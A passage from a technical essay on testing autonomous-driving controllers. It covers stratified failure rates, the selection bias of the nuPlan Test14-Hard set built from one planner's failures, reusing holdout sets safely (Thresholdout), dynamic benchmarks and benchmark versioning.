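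Testing many strata also raises the chance of a false alarm. If two equally good controllers run on ten independent strata, and the developer tests each difference at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The developer should therefore name the most important strata in advance, or demand stronger evidence in each. With ten strata, a 0.5% level keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%.

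### When nobody knows how often a crisis happens

Neither the failure rate within a stratum nor the minimum number of runs depends on W_h. A developer can therefore measure how often cars fail in floods without knowing how often cars encounter floods.

The uncertainty matters when the developer combines the strata. If crises make up anywhere from 0.01% to 1% of operation, B's overall failure rate is between 1.20% and 1.34%, a difference smaller than the ±0.22-point margin of error. But the number of crisis failures per 100,000 scenarios ranges from 1.5 to 150. The average looks reassuringly stable because crises barely affect it, so the developer should also report the range of crisis failures.

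To choose between two controllers, the developer only needs to judge whether crises are more common than a break-even frequency. For controllers A and B in the opening example, that frequency was about 0.8% with all failures counted equally. If a crisis failure does k times the harm of an ordinary one, B is the better choice when crises make up more than about 0.8%/k of scenarios. With k = 100, that is about 8 in 100,000. Judging whether floods are more common than this is easier than finding their exact frequency.

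Operating records can help estimate how often floods occur. If 100,000 independent scenarios from operation include no flood, the 3/n bound puts the frequency of floods below 3 in 100,000, and A would be the better choice if k is 100. But floods come in clusters, so decades of weather data would be a better source than records from one dry summer.

### Test14-Hard, a stratum built from one planner's failures

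nuPlan is a driving benchmark with about 1,300 hours of recordings from four cities. It gives each 15-second simulation a score from 0 to 100 that combines safety, progress and comfort. The other traffic either replays its recorded movements or reacts to the vehicle ahead.

*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests planners on rare situations with a set called Test14-Hard. To build it, the researchers ran PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types and kept the 20 of each type in which it scored lowest. A companion set, Test14-random, has 20 random scenarios of each type. *VLMPlanner* (2025) built its own hard sets by the same method.

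PDM-Closed won nuPlan's 2023 competition. At each step it compares 15 paths and takes the one with the best predicted score, but all 15 follow a route it fixed at the start, and it can't change lanes. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) built RAD, a rule-based planner that can change lanes and looks for new routes at every step. When other traffic reacted to the planner, RAD scored 80.53 on Test14-Hard and PDM-Closed scored 75.19. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many Test14-Hard scenarios are hard because PDM-Closed lacked certain abilities, not because they are inherently complex.

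Their supporting figures for PDM-Closed on Val14, a larger set of mostly ordinary driving, are inconsistent. One table gives 93.20 and another gives 92.12. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, who developed PDM-Closed, report 92 in *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). The difference matters because RAD scored 92.31 on Val14, which is slightly better than PDM-Closed if the lower figure is right and slightly worse if the higher one is.

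Ghosh and colleagues also compare both planners with a human score of 85.96 on Test14-Hard and find that PDM-Closed falls short of it by about twice as much as RAD (four times in another passage). But that human score comes from tests with replayed traffic, and the planners' scores come from tests with reacting traffic. With reacting traffic, the recorded human drives score only 68.80, less than PDM-Closed. A recording can't respond when other cars behave differently than they originally did, so this lower score doesn't mean that PDM-Closed drives better than people, and the comparison has no valid human standard.

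The scores of other planners test the argument better. If the scenarios were hard only for PDM-Closed, the others should do about as well on Test14-Hard as on the random set. The table uses results that Cheng and colleagues published with their code. The last row averages all seven planners that are not based on PDM-Closed, including the three above it.

| Planner | Replayed traffic: random | Replayed traffic: hard | Reacting traffic: random | Reacting traffic: hard |
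|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 90.1 | 65.1 | 91.6 | 75.2 |
| IDM (follows the lane) | 70.4 | 56.2 | 72.4 | 62.3 |
| GameFormer | 80.8 | 66.6 | 79.3 | 68.8 |
| PlanTF | 86.5 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 61.7 |
| Average of seven others | 68.5 | 53.3 | 67.1 | 52.8 |

The seven others lose about 15 points on average with replayed traffic and 14 with reacting traffic, so the scenarios are harder for planners in general. PDM-Closed loses 25 and 16.5 points. The selection method therefore seems to have lowered its score by about 10 more points with replayed traffic, but only about 2 with reacting traffic. With replayed traffic, that is enough to put PDM-Closed behind PlanTF on the hard set, although it beats PlanTF on the random set.

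From Val14 to Test14-Hard, PDM-Closed's score falls by 16.9 points and RAD's by 11.8, so RAD's new abilities remove about 30% of the fall. They also help on InterPlan, a set of artificial scenarios with added obstacles and traffic, where RAD scored 72 and PDM-Closed 42. I think Ghosh and colleagues are right that missing abilities explain some of the hardness, but their evidence doesn't show that these abilities explain most of it.

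Part of the rest comes from the test harness. In nuPlan, a separate program turns the planned path into steering and acceleration. Cheng and colleagues found that, in replayed traffic, the score for recorded human drives fell from 94.0 on the random set to 86.0 on the hard one with the standard program, but only from 96.6 to 91.6 when the car followed the path perfectly. About 3 of the 8 lost points therefore come from the program's errors in following the path. The simulated traffic also affects scores. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's simple reacting traffic with a more realistic version, rule-based planners scored lower and learned ones higher, most clearly on Test14-Hard.

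Choosing scenarios by one planner's failures biases a comparison against that planner, even if it has no special weakness. Suppose planners X and Y each fail in 10% of scenarios, and half of their failures coincide. On a test made up of X's failures, X fails every time and Y only half the time, although their overall failure rates are equal. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) uses such a set, the 68 Val14 scenarios in which its base planner collides. The base planner's collision rate there is 100% by construction, so a modified version can't have a higher one.

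When a planner is retested on scenarios it previously failed, almost any change may look like progress. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, the planner did better on such scenarios whether the reported free distance was right or wrong, probably because stopping earlier was enough. Comparing results with right and wrong distances is a good safeguard because it shows whether the new information helped or only the change in behaviour.

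A fairer hard set would use failures from several planners, as Waymo's difficulty model did. When comparing only two controllers, a developer can build one set from the old controller's failures and another from the new one's, then run both controllers on both sets. This is much like the two-way search in the ACAS X study.

### How repeated tuning wears out a test

Even a well-chosen test becomes less reliable as developers use it. Suppose a team makes 100 versions of a controller, each with a true failure rate of 15% in crises, and tests them all on 544 crisis scenarios. Each measured rate has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the luckiest version would appear to fail in about 11% of crises, and the team would choose it although it is no better than the rest. The effect is smaller in practice because all versions face the same scenarios, so their errors are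 more alike. But tuning can make the problem worse, because the team uses each score to decide what to try next.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a way to reuse a test set safely. The developer can examine the training data freely but can reach the test set, or holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, such as the failure rate of a new version, the algorithm works as follows:

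1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

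Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true average until the developer overfits the training data more times than the budget allows. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. The proof assumes that the holdout is an independent random sample from one fixed distribution and that the developer learns about it only through the algorithm.

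The theorem's guarantee requires far more scenarios than a crisis stratum can supply. Using its constants, I calculate that it requires about 55 million holdout scenarios for 100 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence. The method may work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a stratum of 540. If the developer fixed the same 100 questions in advance, a standard bound would require only about 1,700 scenarios.

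Enrichment can also leave the training set with a different mix of crises from the holdout. The two averages then differ even without overfitting, and every such difference uses up some of the budget. The theorem allows any other dataset in place of the training set, so the developer can use a tuning set with the same mix as the holdout.

Answering only "pass" or "fail" is more practical. Dwork and colleagues analyse a method of this kind too, and the method in *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also releases only yes-or-no answers. This works because it limits how many different versions the developer could test. If the developer tests ten versions and chooses each one using only the earlier answers, there is one possible first version, two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on, or 1,023 in total. A test large enough to be accurate for all 1,023 is accurate for whichever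 ten the developer submits.

For K possible versions, a tolerance τ and an accepted error probability β, the necessary number of independent runs is

n = ln(K/β) / (2τ²)

With K = 1,023, τ = 0.05 and β = 0.05, this gives about 2,000 runs. The test then has a 95% chance of not understating any submitted version's failure rate by 5 percentage points or more. Ten fresh test sets with the same assurance would need about 10,600 runs in total. This reduction in runs disappears if the developer learns more than the verdict.

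Both methods show only that a result holds for other scenarios from the same distribution, so held-out classes remain necessary.

### Adding each round's failures to the test

A developer can keep extending an old test with the current controller's failures instead of protecting it. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyse this process for classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. In each round, developers train a classifier on the current data, people find its mistakes, and the next dataset mixes those mistakes with the earlier data. A majority vote of all the classifiers gives the final answer.

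Suppose developers can always reduce the error on the current dataset to ε, but no further. Shirali and colleagues prove that three rounds reduce the majority vote's error to the order of ε², provided the initial data resemble the real distribution. With ε = 5%, that is roughly 0.25%, up to a constant factor. More rounds may not help, because in the worst case a new classifier makes its permitted mistakes on examples that earlier ones got right, and the error never falls below ε²/8, or about 0.03% here.

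A more elaborate scheme repeats the three-round process three times, each time adding the mistakes made by the combined classifiers so far. It guarantees an error on the order of ε³ but needs nine rounds of training and data collection. In simulations of the basic scheme on images and sentence pairs, the error levelled off above zero even though a perfect solution existed.

These results don't transfer directly to controllers. The theory assumes that people find every kind of mistake in proportion to its frequency, and it ignores the limits of small samples. Its final answer also comes from a vote, which can be dangerous in control. If one policy would pass an obstacle on the left, another would pass it on the right and a third would brake, there may be no majority, and averaging their steering could send the car straight into the obstacle.

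The result about wrong labels is more useful. If some examples have random labels, no classifier can get them all right, so they keep returning as mistakes. Shirali and colleagues prove that such examples can come to make up a substantial share of the dataset. Unsolvable scenarios have the same effect on a controller's test. If 1% of newly generated scenarios are unsolvable and the controller fails in 4% of the rest, about 20% of its failures come from unsolvable scenarios. If the controller improves until it fails in only 0.5% of the solvable scenarios, that share rises to about 67%. The solvability check therefore becomes more important as the controller gets better.

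### Test versions

A benchmark needs a new version number whenever its scenarios, simulator, traffic, metrics or pass rules change, and every published score should state the version. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which describes the driving benchmark NAVSIM v2, discourages researchers from reporting results on unofficial test sets as NAVSIM v2 results. For example, a researcher might apply the new metric to the first version's test without the two-stage simulation that the second version requires. The score may be correct, but readers would compare it with results from a different test.

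When a new version of the benchmark comes out, the old and new controllers should both run on both versions, and the old test should stay in use. Keeping one simple controller unchanged also helps, because if its score changes on unchanged scenarios, something in the harness has changed.

The old test is most useful if its scenarios and random seeds stay the same, because the developer can then compare two controllers run by run. Suppose the old controller fails in 120 of 10,000 ordinary scenarios and the new one fails in 135. If they ran on separate samples, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if they ran the same scenarios, and 20 changed from pass to fail while 5 changed from fail to pass, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.4% of the time. The developer can also replay those 20 scenarios to find out what got worse.
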